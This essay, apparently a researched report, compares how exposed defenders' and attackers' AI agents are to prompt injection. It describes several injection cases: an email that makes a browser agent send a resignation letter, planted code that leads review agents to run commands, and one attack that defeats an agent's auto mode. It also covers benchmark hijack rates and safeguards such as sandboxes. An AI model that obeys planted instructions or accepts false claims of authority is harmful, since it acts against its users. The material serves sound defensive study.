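# Are defenders' AI agents more exposed to attack than attackers' AI agents?

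## Attack surface, prompt injection and the two sides of the question

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools to open files, run commands, browse websites and send messages. Organisations use agents to answer mail, write software and watch their networks for intruders, and intruders use them to break in. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which attackers and defenders both used Claude, the company's AI model. A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state built an intrusion system on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and aimed it at roughly 30 organisations. The agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic's investigators then used Claude to go through the data from the case.

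Both sides were relying on the same family of models, and nobody has managed to stop adversaries from redirecting such models with text. An organisation that deploys agents therefore gives attackers new things to manipulate. An attacker's agents have the same weakness, because they have to read whatever the target shows them. They also run on accounts and servers that somebody else may be able to shut down. The weakness does not cancel out, because the two sides use agents differently and have different amounts to lose. The defender's dilemma is the claim that a defender must stop every attack while an attacker needs only one success. It does not settle which side's agents are more exposed, because it leaves out anything a defender can do to the attacker's own tools.

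### How text can hijack an agent

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the steps of this loop in the company's programming agent. Software around the model, called the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions and the user's request into a text called the prompt. The model then generates a response. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model responds to the longer prompt. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

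*RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents resist manipulation, gives a more formal account. Before turn *j*, the model receives a context *c<sub>j</sub>* containing the standing instructions, the list of tools, the user's request, and every earlier action and the observation *o* it returned. An observation might be a search result, an email or a reply from another program. Observations are the only part of the context that comes from outside the people and systems the agent's owner trusts, so an outsider has to use them to steer the agent.

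Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a report on office recycling. The model calls a file-reading tool, and the harness adds the whole report to the context. On page nine, somebody has typed that any assistant summarising the document should finish with a limerick about cardboard. The model now generates its answer from one continuous text that contains both the employee's request and that sentence. It may ignore the sentence, mention it as an oddity, or end the summary with a limerick. If it adds the limerick, the report's author has determined part of what the agent does without having access to the employee's computer or touching the agent.

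The sentence on page nine is a prompt injection, which is text that an adversary places in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is an indirect injection because it arrived through a file rather than the user's typing. A hijack occurs when an injection succeeds and the agent acts for the adversary. Writing a limerick is harmless, but the same steps can cause harm. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack, found by an automated attacker in internal testing, on the company's browser agent. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead.

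Engineers solved a similar problem in older software. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that processors offer a comparable protection, since they can make memory that holds code executable but not writable, and memory that holds data writable but not executable. A language model has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data, but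 the marks are themselves part of the text from which the model predicts.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured inside the models how little the marking achieves. Developers wrap each passage in tags that show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained small classifiers to identify a passage's tag from the model's internal activity, using identical passages under different tags so that only the tag could make a difference. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. In one open model, text in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with a probability of 85 per cent under the correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's. Style therefore mattered more than the tag, and an outsider who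 writes a web page has complete control over its style even though they can't control its tag.

Training agents to ignore every instruction that arrives through a tool would break them, because some tasks require following such instructions. *RAISED* notes that a website may ask the visitor to enter a code from an email, and an agent that ignores the request cannot finish its task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give a harder example, an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether the claim of approval is true. They argue informally that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without also stopping legitimate business, because an attacker can always assert the fact that would make the action proper,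 and a rule that rejects the assertion will also reject it when it is true. They also tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which asserted an authority that the user had not granted. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the halves apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The argument applies to an agent that cannot check what it reads. An agent that can look up the approval in the finance system is less vulnerable, and a control outside the model, such as a rule that mail may go only to approved addresses, applies whatever the model generates. The impossibility is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. Still, OpenAI describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C advises organisations to plan for the risk that remains after every precaution.

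This mechanism works the same way on attackers' agents as on defenders'. An attacker's agent learns about a network from what the network's machines return, such as web pages, error messages and lists of files. It cannot navigate the network if it discards that material as untrustworthy.

### Security agents, business agents and attacking agents

A security agent does defensive work, such as sorting alerts, analysing malware, reviewing code or responding to a break-in, so it has to read suspicious material. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, showed in 2026 that instructions planted in untrusted open-source code could lead popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to run the attacker's commands on the reviewer's machine. They had asked the agents to check the code for security problems.

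Business agents do an organisation's ordinary work, such as handling mail and calendars, browsing the web, writing software and dealing with customers. Organisations don't buy them for security, but still have to secure them. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as places where its browser agent may encounter hostile instructions, and calls the attack surface "effectively unbounded".

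An attacking agent carries out some or all of an intrusion. According to Anthropic, the one in the espionage campaign mapped its targets' internal services, tried stolen passwords, queried databases and sorted the data it took by intelligence value. At each step, it was reading text from its targets' machines.

Security specialists usually treat attacks on AI agents separately from the criminal use of agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, covers attacks on agents in legitimate use and sets aside criminal use as a distinct risk. A comparison of the two sides has to cover both, and it has to count business agents as well as security agents on the defenders' side. A hospital could run a flawless security agent and still lose patient records through the agent that books appointments. The people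 exposed may also do no defending themselves. Lohn (2025) observes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the defender and the target are often different organisations. One company writes the antivirus program, another filters the traffic, and a third suffers the break-in. The defenders' side therefore also includes small firms that have an AI assistant but no security staff.

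### Reach, susceptibility, stakes and recovery

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For an agent, this includes every channel through which an adversary can feed it text. But the number of these points does not show how much harm to expect. If two mail agents read the same inbox, an attacker could do more harm through one that can make payments than through one that can only sort messages. Exposure means the harm a side can expect from attacks on its own AI, and it has four parts.

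*Reach* is whether the adversary can get input to the agent. Anyone with an email address can reach an agent that reads email. A defender can reach an attacking agent only once it has arrived at the defender's systems, or by taking control of the servers and accounts behind it.

*Susceptibility* is whether the input works once it arrives. It depends on the model, its training and how plausible the text is in its setting. The two sides are probably most alike in this respect because both can rent the same models, though owners configure their agents differently. The operators of the espionage campaign got past Claude's training by falsely claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. In that case the agent was deceived by its own user rather than by text injected from outside, but both methods rely on the agent's inability to check a claim.

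*Stakes* are what a hijacked agent can access or change. David C suggests assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an injection that does little to an agent in a closed test environment could leak data or alter systems if the agent held stored passwords and could read the whole disk. Attackers' agents also hold valuable information. The espionage group's system kept running notes of the services it found, the passwords it harvested and the data it extracted, so a defender who hijacked such an agent might learn who the other victims were.

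*Recovery* is how fast the owner can notice the hijack and replace the agent. Restarting a program takes seconds, but many agents save notes between tasks, and an injection that gets into those notes can keep steering the agent long after the original message is gone. A company may also have to cancel passwords, reverse payments and work out what leaked. An attacker may need to find new accounts and servers. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. How much a ban hurts the group depends on how soon it can open new accounts or switch to a model that runs on its own hardware.

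Reach and stakes have a counterpart in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which borrows from older software analysis the idea that an attacker needs both a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that is dangerous in the wrong hands. If either is missing, the attack fails, which suggests that the parts multiply:

expected harm ≈ hostile inputs that reach the agent × share that work × harm per hijack

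Recovery affects the last term, because harm accumulates until the owner steps in. If 100 hostile emails a month reach a firm's mail agent and one in a hundred works, the agent is hijacked once a month. If an intruder's agent meets planted instructions on three networks a month and one in three works, it is also hijacked once a month, although it is about thirty times as susceptible. These numbers are invented, but they show why a laboratory result on susceptibility is not enough to determine which side is more exposed.

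### What the offence-defence balance measures

The offence-defence balance is how hard or costly it is to attack successfully, relative to preventing attack. The idea comes from the study of war between states, where Robert Jervis used it in 1978 to ask when countries have reason to strike first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it loosely as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it more exactly by comparing the investment each side needs to win. Lohn lists other versions, including ones based on damage done, the power to coerce and inconvenience, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable.

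Cost is the most natural measure, but it is difficult to use. Lohn reports that published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude. Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), subtracts each side's costs from its benefits, and insists that this be done for one operation and one pair of adversaries at a time. Her example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. But each side valued the outcome at much more than it spent, so the expense would not necessarily deter another attempt.

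Success rates also depend on what counts as success. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 contests in which two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had fifteen minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of cases, while the attacking agents gained access in 28.3 per cent, a clear lead for defence. Defence no longer led when the researchers counted only repairs that kept the machine's services running (23.9 per cent), or only those where services kept running and no intruder got in (15.2 per cent). The difference from the attackers' rate was not statistically significant on either stricter count, but with 46 team results the study could easily have missed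 a real difference.

These contests scored break-ins and repairs, not hijacks of the agents themselves. Measuring damage alone would capture most of the harm to defenders when their agents are manipulated, but very little of the harm to attackers. When an attacker hijacks a company's payment agent, the company's loss counts as damage. But a defender who misleads an attacking agent makes the intruder spend more time and money or give up, which a damage figure would not record.

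## Structural arguments about which side is more exposed

### Two dilemmas at two stages of an intrusion

Security specialists argued about whether attackers or defenders have the easier job long before either side had AI agents. *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) describes the defender's dilemma, in which an intruder who exploits any one victim can go on to compromise the whole organisation, and the intruder's dilemma, in which a defender who detects any one sign of the intruder can start to respond.

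The two statements seem to contradict each other, but they apply to different stages of an attack. Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015), in *The Defender's Dilemma*, a study for the research organisation RAND, divide many attacks into two stages. The attacker first gains a foothold, for example on an employee's computer, and then uses it to move through the network towards something valuable. The study calls an organisation's resistance to the first stage external hardness and its resistance to the second internal hardness. It treats both as probabilities between 0 and 1, which amounts to this:

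expected loss = (1 − external hardness) × (1 − internal hardness) × value at risk

The defender's dilemma describes the first stage. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security company CrowdStrike. If a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks, an attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.993).

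The intruder's dilemma describes the second stage, where the same arithmetic works against the attacker. If an intruder takes 20 steps inside a network and each has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. Bejtlich argues that the more systems an intrusion spreads to, the more likely somebody is to notice it.

Both calculations assume that each try is independent of the others, which is doubtful because 500 copies of one email may all fail for the same reason. The first also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, and the second that somebody sees the alert and acts on it. Bejtlich concedes that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which is often outside the team's control. Most of the 18 chief information security officers whom Libicki and colleagues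 interviewed expected attackers to keep their advantage. But Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a blog post by a specialist in detecting intrusions, argues that people who think hackers need to succeed only once misunderstand how a typical attack works.

A company's mail agent is a new way in that anybody can try as often as they like, while an attacking agent runs its main risk after it gets in. The dilemmas therefore suggest that defenders' agents are most exposed at the edge of the network and attackers' agents are most exposed inside it. They don't show that the two risks are equal, because an intruder sets off an alert by making one mistake, whereas hijacking an attacking agent also requires it to obey text that the defender has planted.

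### Lohn's eighteen arguments

Lohn reviewed the literature on cyber conflict and collected nine arguments that defence has the advantage and nine that offence does, then considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each.

| Arguments for a defensive advantage | Arguments for an offensive advantage |
|---|---|
| Defenders shape the digital terrain | An attacker needs only one success |
| Defenders can build in resilience | Attackers choose the moment |
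| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose the victim |
| Defenders can supply their own computing power | Attackers choose the goal |
| Attackers have to get through every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defence has to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defence involves more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Defenders repeat the same weakness in many places |
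| Attackers lack legitimacy | Many systems depend on a few shared components |

Several of these arguments concern how easily an adversary can get text to an agent. Organisations usually have to be easy to find so that they can offer their services, while attackers try to stay hidden. Lohn adds that if AI makes attacks more frequent, defenders will have more opportunities to trace them to their source.

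Defenders gain some advantages once the attacking agent is on their network. They decide which machines connect to each other and who may open which files, and they can record almost anything that happens on the network. The attacker also needs somewhere to run the model. Running it on the victim's machines limits the attacker to a small model, because heavy computation could attract attention. Running a larger model elsewhere means exchanging data with it, which defenders may notice and cut off. If the model is on an AI company's servers, the company can monitor and log the attacker's requests. Lohn also suggests that defenders could question a captured agent, or test it in isolation, to find out what it was meant to do, though the answer might be out of date because the operators can change an agent's instructions at any time.

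Defenders collect more network data than their staff can read. An AI system could read far more of it, but attackers can influence what the data contains. Lohn warns that attackers can make AI systems detect things that are not there or miss things that are. The danger is greater if the system can also act, because an attacker who deceives a security agent that can shut down or wipe machines could get it to do so.

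The law forbids almost all attacks apart from espionage by states, so an attacker who loses an account or a server has little lawful recourse. The law also severely limits companies' use of offensive techniques in their own defence, so a company that wants to get text to an attacker's agent mostly has to wait until the agent enters the company's network.

The claim that attackers can quickly rebuild what defenders destroy comes from a separate set of 48 propositions about cyber conflict by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog, which Lohn also examines. Lohn expects AI to help attackers rebuild their tools faster. Accounts and false identities may take longer to rebuild, especially if they need human followers to look genuine. Infrastructure providers can also slow attackers by checking who their customers are.

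Lohn discusses the weakness of AI agents most directly when considering the argument that defenders repeat the same flaw in many places. AI systems tend to be open to the same kinds of manipulation, whether they are used for attack or defence, so Lohn finds it unclear which side benefits when offensive and defensive agents meet. But Lohn thinks putting vulnerable AI components into more systems probably makes defence harder.

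The first of these judgements is about a contest between agents during an intrusion, while the second is about how much defenders have to protect, which grows as businesses adopt agents even if no attacker uses AI. Lohn adds that although people are often the weakest part of security, a hacker can't control them directly through a network, so replacing them with agents removes an obstacle for attackers.

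### Which side can afford an unreliable agent

Defenders have to keep their systems running while they protect them. Lohn's example is the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries. Attackers can put up with more failure because one success may be enough.

*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, a personal essay on AI in security, applies this argument to language models. An attacker can ask a model for twenty fraudulent emails and send only the best one, but a defender who lets a model disconnect suspicious machines suffers from every wrong decision. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the agent sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret, and some of the break-ins succeeded anyway. According to the essay, the same errors in a defender's incident reports would waste time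 and misdirect the investigation.

The argument works best when the attacker can check the model's output before using it. This is easy with an email but much harder with a command to be run in somebody else's network. If the attacker tries a password that the model made up, the defender can see the failed login. Lohn accepts that failures can reveal an attacker's intentions, infrastructure and capabilities.

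Retrying also protects an agent less from an adversary than from its own random errors. Each new run gives the operator another chance to find a way through the network, but it also gives any planted text another chance to work. Suppose a defender has planted an instruction that an attacking agent follows one time in three. If the operator runs the agent ten times and it reads the instruction each time, the chance that it obeys at least once is about 98 per cent, assuming the runs are independent.

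Defenders can also reduce the harm from errors. The essay recommends letting the model propose actions while separate software checks them against fixed rules, limits how many machines they can affect, and makes them reversible. Defenders control the sensors and settings this requires. The same safeguards would reduce the harm from a hijack.

The reliability argument also depends on how often models make mistakes. In April 2025, Lohn described AI as often too unreliable for full autonomy, and models have improved greatly since then. Fewer ordinary errors should weaken the attacker's advantage, but they also encourage companies to use more agents and give them more power, which could make a hijack more damaging.

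### Flaws that defenders can't simply patch

Hoffman's two papers from 2021 are mostly about older kinds of AI, such as classifiers that label files or network traffic as harmful or harmless. In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, Hoffman argues that defenders who rely on such systems give attackers new flaws to look for. Developers have to retrain a classifier to fix a flaw, because the flaw lies in the patterns it has learned from data rather than in code that a programmer could correct, and the retraining may leave it vulnerable to a different deception. Hoffman cites researchers who defeated 13 proposed defences whose designers had tested them against attackers who adapt.

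Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found a flaw of this kind in an antivirus product from Cylance. The product treated certain sequences of characters as strong evidence that a file was harmless. When the researchers attached these sequences to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84 per cent of them as harmless. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the trick as a "universal bypass" and said it fixed the flaw soon after learning of it.

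Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, explains why making a classifier harder to fool can make it less accurate. An image classifier might learn to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures are standing in it. An attacker could then fool the classifier by adding snow to a picture of a husky. The developers could train it to ignore snow, but it would then make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, where snow is usually a useful clue.

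Antivirus developers face the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness, the ability to keep working when somebody tries to deceive the system. They can choose, for example, between a product that catches 99 per cent of malware but fails completely when an attacker disguises a file, and one that detects the disguised file but misses more ordinary malware. Some classifiers learn only the signs that a file is malicious, so attackers can't hide malware by adding harmless-looking features to it. These classifiers are less accurate overall, and Microsoft's antivirus service uses three of them alongside other defences.

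Hoffman argues that the trade-off won't hold back attackers in the same way, because they often need a tool to work only once. This is true of a disguised file but less true of an agent that has to find its way through a network, because the agent must repeatedly interpret what it reads correctly. Hoffman also notes that an attacker in a real operation has to succeed in a series of steps, which supports this objection. Hoffman adds that disguises which fool classifiers in experiments rarely become real threats, because they often stop the malware from working or another defence catches it.

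### The case that defenders are more exposed

A company's mail agent keeps the same address and the same access to the company's files from day to day, so an attacker can study it for months, try a message, see it fail and send a better one. Lohn notes that attackers could test a manipulation billions of times on the target or a similar system before using it. Many companies build their agents on commercial models, so an attacker can rent the same model and practise on it.

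Defenders' agents also have permissions that an intruder would otherwise have to steal. A security agent may be able to close accounts or disconnect machines, and a business agent may be able to make payments. A company can't easily stop using a compromised agent if its staff depend on it, whereas an intruder can often leave one network and attack another.

This argument is strong for agents that anybody can contact, but it leaves out what defenders can learn from failed attacks. Krasser's attacker gets all 500 tries only if nobody reacts to the earlier ones. The owner of a permanent agent also has time to collect examples of hostile messages. Lohn observes that defenders share what they learn, so an attack on one company can help protect others. How much this helps depends on whether anybody recognises the messages as attacks.

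The case also assumes that an agent's powers are fixed. But the owner can stop a mail agent from making payments or, as Libicki and colleagues suggest, isolate the most sensitive part of the network. Either measure makes the system less useful, so owners may decide against it, and small companies without security staff may never consider it.

Not all agents are easy to find and study. Hoffman points out in the first paper that attackers do best when they know how their target works, and that Skylight's researchers benefited from public information about Cylance's product. An agent that sorts alerts inside a private network is harder to examine. But an attacker may not have to find it, because any action that triggers an alert can deliver text to the agent, for example in a file name or user account name.

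### The case that attackers are more exposed

An intruder's agent has to navigate using information from the defender's machines, and it has nobody inside the company to confirm that information. Hoffman calls this the defenders' home-field advantage. Defenders can set up decoys before an intruder arrives, and might eventually use AI to rearrange the network while the intruder is inside it.

The argument assumes that defenders know their own networks. Lohn qualifies the claim that defenders can observe everything by quoting Rob Joyce, who once ran the offensive hacking team at the US National Security Agency. Joyce said that defenders know which technologies they intended to use, while his team knew which ones were actually in use. A company that has forgotten about a server is unlikely to have planted anything on it. Defenders therefore have the advantage only if they prepare, and many of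 the organisations that attackers choose will have done nothing.

A company's network also receives documents from outsiders, including customers, suppliers and attackers. The company's own agents read many of the same files an intruder's agent would, so an instruction the defender plants to hijack the intruder's agent could hijack one of the company's agents instead. The defender can reduce this risk by planting instructions where no legitimate agent should look, but that requires knowing what every agent in the company reads.

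Some attacking agents never enter the defender's network. Lohn points out that attackers can look for flaws in open-source software on their own machines, without exchanging any data with the victim. An agent that writes fraudulent emails may read little beyond public web pages. The argument from terrain therefore applies mainly to agents that explore networks after a break-in.

Planted text may also stop working once attackers learn to expect it. When Libicki and colleagues simulated ten years of security spending, the tools that attackers could work around lost much of their value. By the tenth year, attackers could work around only one of the twelve most useful tools, and it had come onto the market that year. This result partly reflects the model's assumption that attackers would develop countermeasures, but that assumption is reasonable for planted instructions, since an attacker can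 collect examples and build a filter against them.

Finally, a hijack has to harm the attacker. An attacker who runs a hundred disposable copies of an agent, each with access to only one victim's data, loses little when a defender misleads one of them, but could lose the whole campaign if a single misled agent keeps the passwords and stolen files of thirty victims.

### Why nobody can simply add the arguments up

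The arguments for the two sides are compatible, because each side's agents are exposed wherever they read text that the other side can write, and the two sides can write in different places. The question is how much harm results, and Lohn does not weigh the arguments against each other.

Counting the arguments would be meaningless, because the nine on each side are just those Lohn found in the literature, and some of them overlap. The claims that an attacker needs only one success and that an attacker must get through every layer are parts of the same calculation. Lohn explains that the attacker has to beat every defence within a single campaign, but may be able to run many campaigns and needs only one of them to work.

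Suppose a company and an intruder each have their agent hijacked once a month. The company might lose an hour of work if its agent can only draft replies, or $200,000 if it can pay invoices. The intruder might lose ten minutes if its agent is one of many disposable copies, or months of work if it holds the records of every victim. All eighteen arguments could be true in each of these cases, even though the side with more to lose would differ between them.

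Libicki and colleagues had to put numbers on such quantities to build their model of security spending. The data needed to fill in the model and check its results did not exist, so they let users set more than two dozen parameters.

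## Experiments that attack defenders' agents

Researchers have measured susceptibility more closely than the other three parts of exposure. They hide instructions in emails, web pages or code, give the material to an agent, and count how often the agent follows the instructions. Most of these experiments use commercial models.

### How often injections work on current models

The security company Gray Swan held a public competition to hijack AI agents without their users noticing, with help from AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model resisted all of them.

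Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a fixed test. It selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and set them in 37 scenarios, in which a hijacked agent might leak private data, destroy files or send money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, reports that a single attack succeeded against it 0.1 per cent of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 per cent chance of at least one success. With 15 attempts, the chance was 6.5 per cent against the previous model, Fable 5. It was 9.2 per cent against the strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most of the rest.

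Progress against these attacks has therefore been fast at Anthropic and uneven across the industry. But the test probably understates the danger from a determined attacker, because Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants did not target. Fable 5.1 faced attacks designed for other models.

OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so their figures can't be compared. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of 2.94 to 3.77 per cent for indirect injections against the three versions of GPT-5.6. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against one version, Sol, only about 0.05 per cent of the time. The indirect rate matters more here, because outsiders can't usually type into an employee's chat. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) cites an October report by OpenAI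 that the next Sol model resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect injections, so 2.87 per cent succeeded. If the two tests are comparable, the rate fell by about a quarter.

A very low attack success rate may also mean that a test has become too easy. The security vendor PromptArmor tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The company says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a model that passes every other test may still fail on more realistic work.

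### Many attempts and attackers who adapt

Even if each injection has a low success rate, a hijack can still become likely over many attempts, as with Krasser's 500. Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises those inboxes.

Anthropic's coding tests show how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade, an automated attacker, on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5 with its injection detectors switched on, 0.39 per cent of attempts succeeded, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios.

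If every attempt had an independent 0.39 per cent chance of success, Shade would have had a roughly 54 per cent chance (1 − 0.9961<sup>200</sup>) of breaking each scenario within 200 attempts, and would have broken about 22 scenarios. The successes must therefore have clustered in the weaker scenarios. An attacker who has to hijack one particular agent may gain little from extra attempts if that agent's task resists injection, but one who will accept any victim gains more, because trying many agents helps find the weak ones.

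The results for Fable 5.1 vary greatly with the task and the attacker:

| Test of Fable 5.1 by Anthropic and Gray Swan | Successful attempts, without and with added safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker, 200 attempts each | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 of 40, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker, 200 attempts each | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |
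| Operating a computer's screen, Shade attacker, 200 attempts each | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 of 14, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks made for an older model, 10 attempts each | 2.64%, 0% | 10 of 110, 0 of 110 |

In the first three tests, the added safeguards were detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browsing test used "auto mode", which combines these detectors with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. No attack got past auto mode in 110 scenarios, but that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7 per cent. The attacks were also designed to beat an older model, not auto mode.

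The stronger Shade attacker trained for longer than the earlier one and on more varied attacks, which raised its success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9 to 57 per cent. The same model can therefore have a hijack rate of 0.1 per cent or 57 per cent, depending on how much work went into the attack.

Another of Anthropic's safeguards contributed to the high figures. When a filter flags a request as possible cyberattack work, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64 per cent of requests under the stronger attacker. Every successful attack was on the older model, and none was among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This comparison may overstate the newer model's advantage, because the filter could have diverted the most dangerous attacks. The two models did about equally well on Gray Swan's fixed attacks. Still, the arrangement could disadvantage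 defenders, whose security agents routinely handle malware and attack code and so may trigger the filter more often than other agents.

Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, arguing that real attackers seldom know how their target has set up its agent and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first point is weaker for a standard product, because an attacker can practise on it. wunderwuzzi (2026), who writes a blog on hacking AI systems, tried something close to this in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, building a single attack for Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, had run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against that product, and none had succeeded. In wunderwuzzi's attack, the user only had to ask for a summary of a website, and the attacker's code ran on the user's machine in 60 to 80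 per cent of a small number of attempts.

Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs measured how the product handled a range of attacks that were new to it, while wunderwuzzi looked for one attack that worked. A company needs a measurement like Trajectory Labs' to predict how many ordinary hostile emails will succeed, and a search like wunderwuzzi's if it expects a skilled attacker to study its agent.

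Training a model on more attacks does not always make it safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden used two automated attack tools to collect prompt injections that worked on a small open model. The team then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's collection. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks did worse against unfamiliar attacks than the copy trained on 4,282. At worst, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute it partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times.

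Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because they were easy to attack. Anthropic's results also show that training can nearly eliminate known attacks but is less effective against attackers who adapt.

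### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Engineers can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit the harm they do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that decisions about an agent's memory, tool permissions and ability to delegate to other agents can contain a hijack or make it worse. It adds that tighter security makes agents harder to use.

Isolation is the simplest such design. The owner runs the agent on a separate machine, or in a restricted environment called a sandbox, without passwords or access to anything valuable. wunderwuzzi recommends isolation and monitoring, and warns that auto mode is no substitute for either. Isolation suits an agent that edits a copy of some code better than it suits a mail agent, which needs access to the mailbox to do its job. Sandboxes also have flaws. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* lists two in Claude Code's sandbox that were published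 in 2026.

Another design requires a person to approve each risky action. The person may catch the hijack, but having to watch the agent removes much of the benefit of automation, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's auto mode addresses this problem by using a classifier to approve actions that look safe, leaving only the rest for the user to review. This requires less of the user's attention but relies on another model, which can also make mistakes, to spot unsafe actions.

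A stricter design separates planning from reading. Suppose an employee asks an agent to forward the latest invoice to the accounts department. One model sees only this request and sets the steps, including the recipient's address. A second model reads the emails to find the invoice but has no tools. Hidden text in an email might make the second model choose the wrong invoice, but it can't change where the invoice goes, because the first model never reads that text and ordinary software carries out the plan.

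However, the plan can't adapt freely to the contents of the emails, so the design works for "forward the latest invoice" but not for "deal with whatever this customer needs". Incident response is closer to the second task, because an investigator chooses each step based on what they found in the last log. The agents that read the most hostile material may therefore be among the hardest to restrict in this way.

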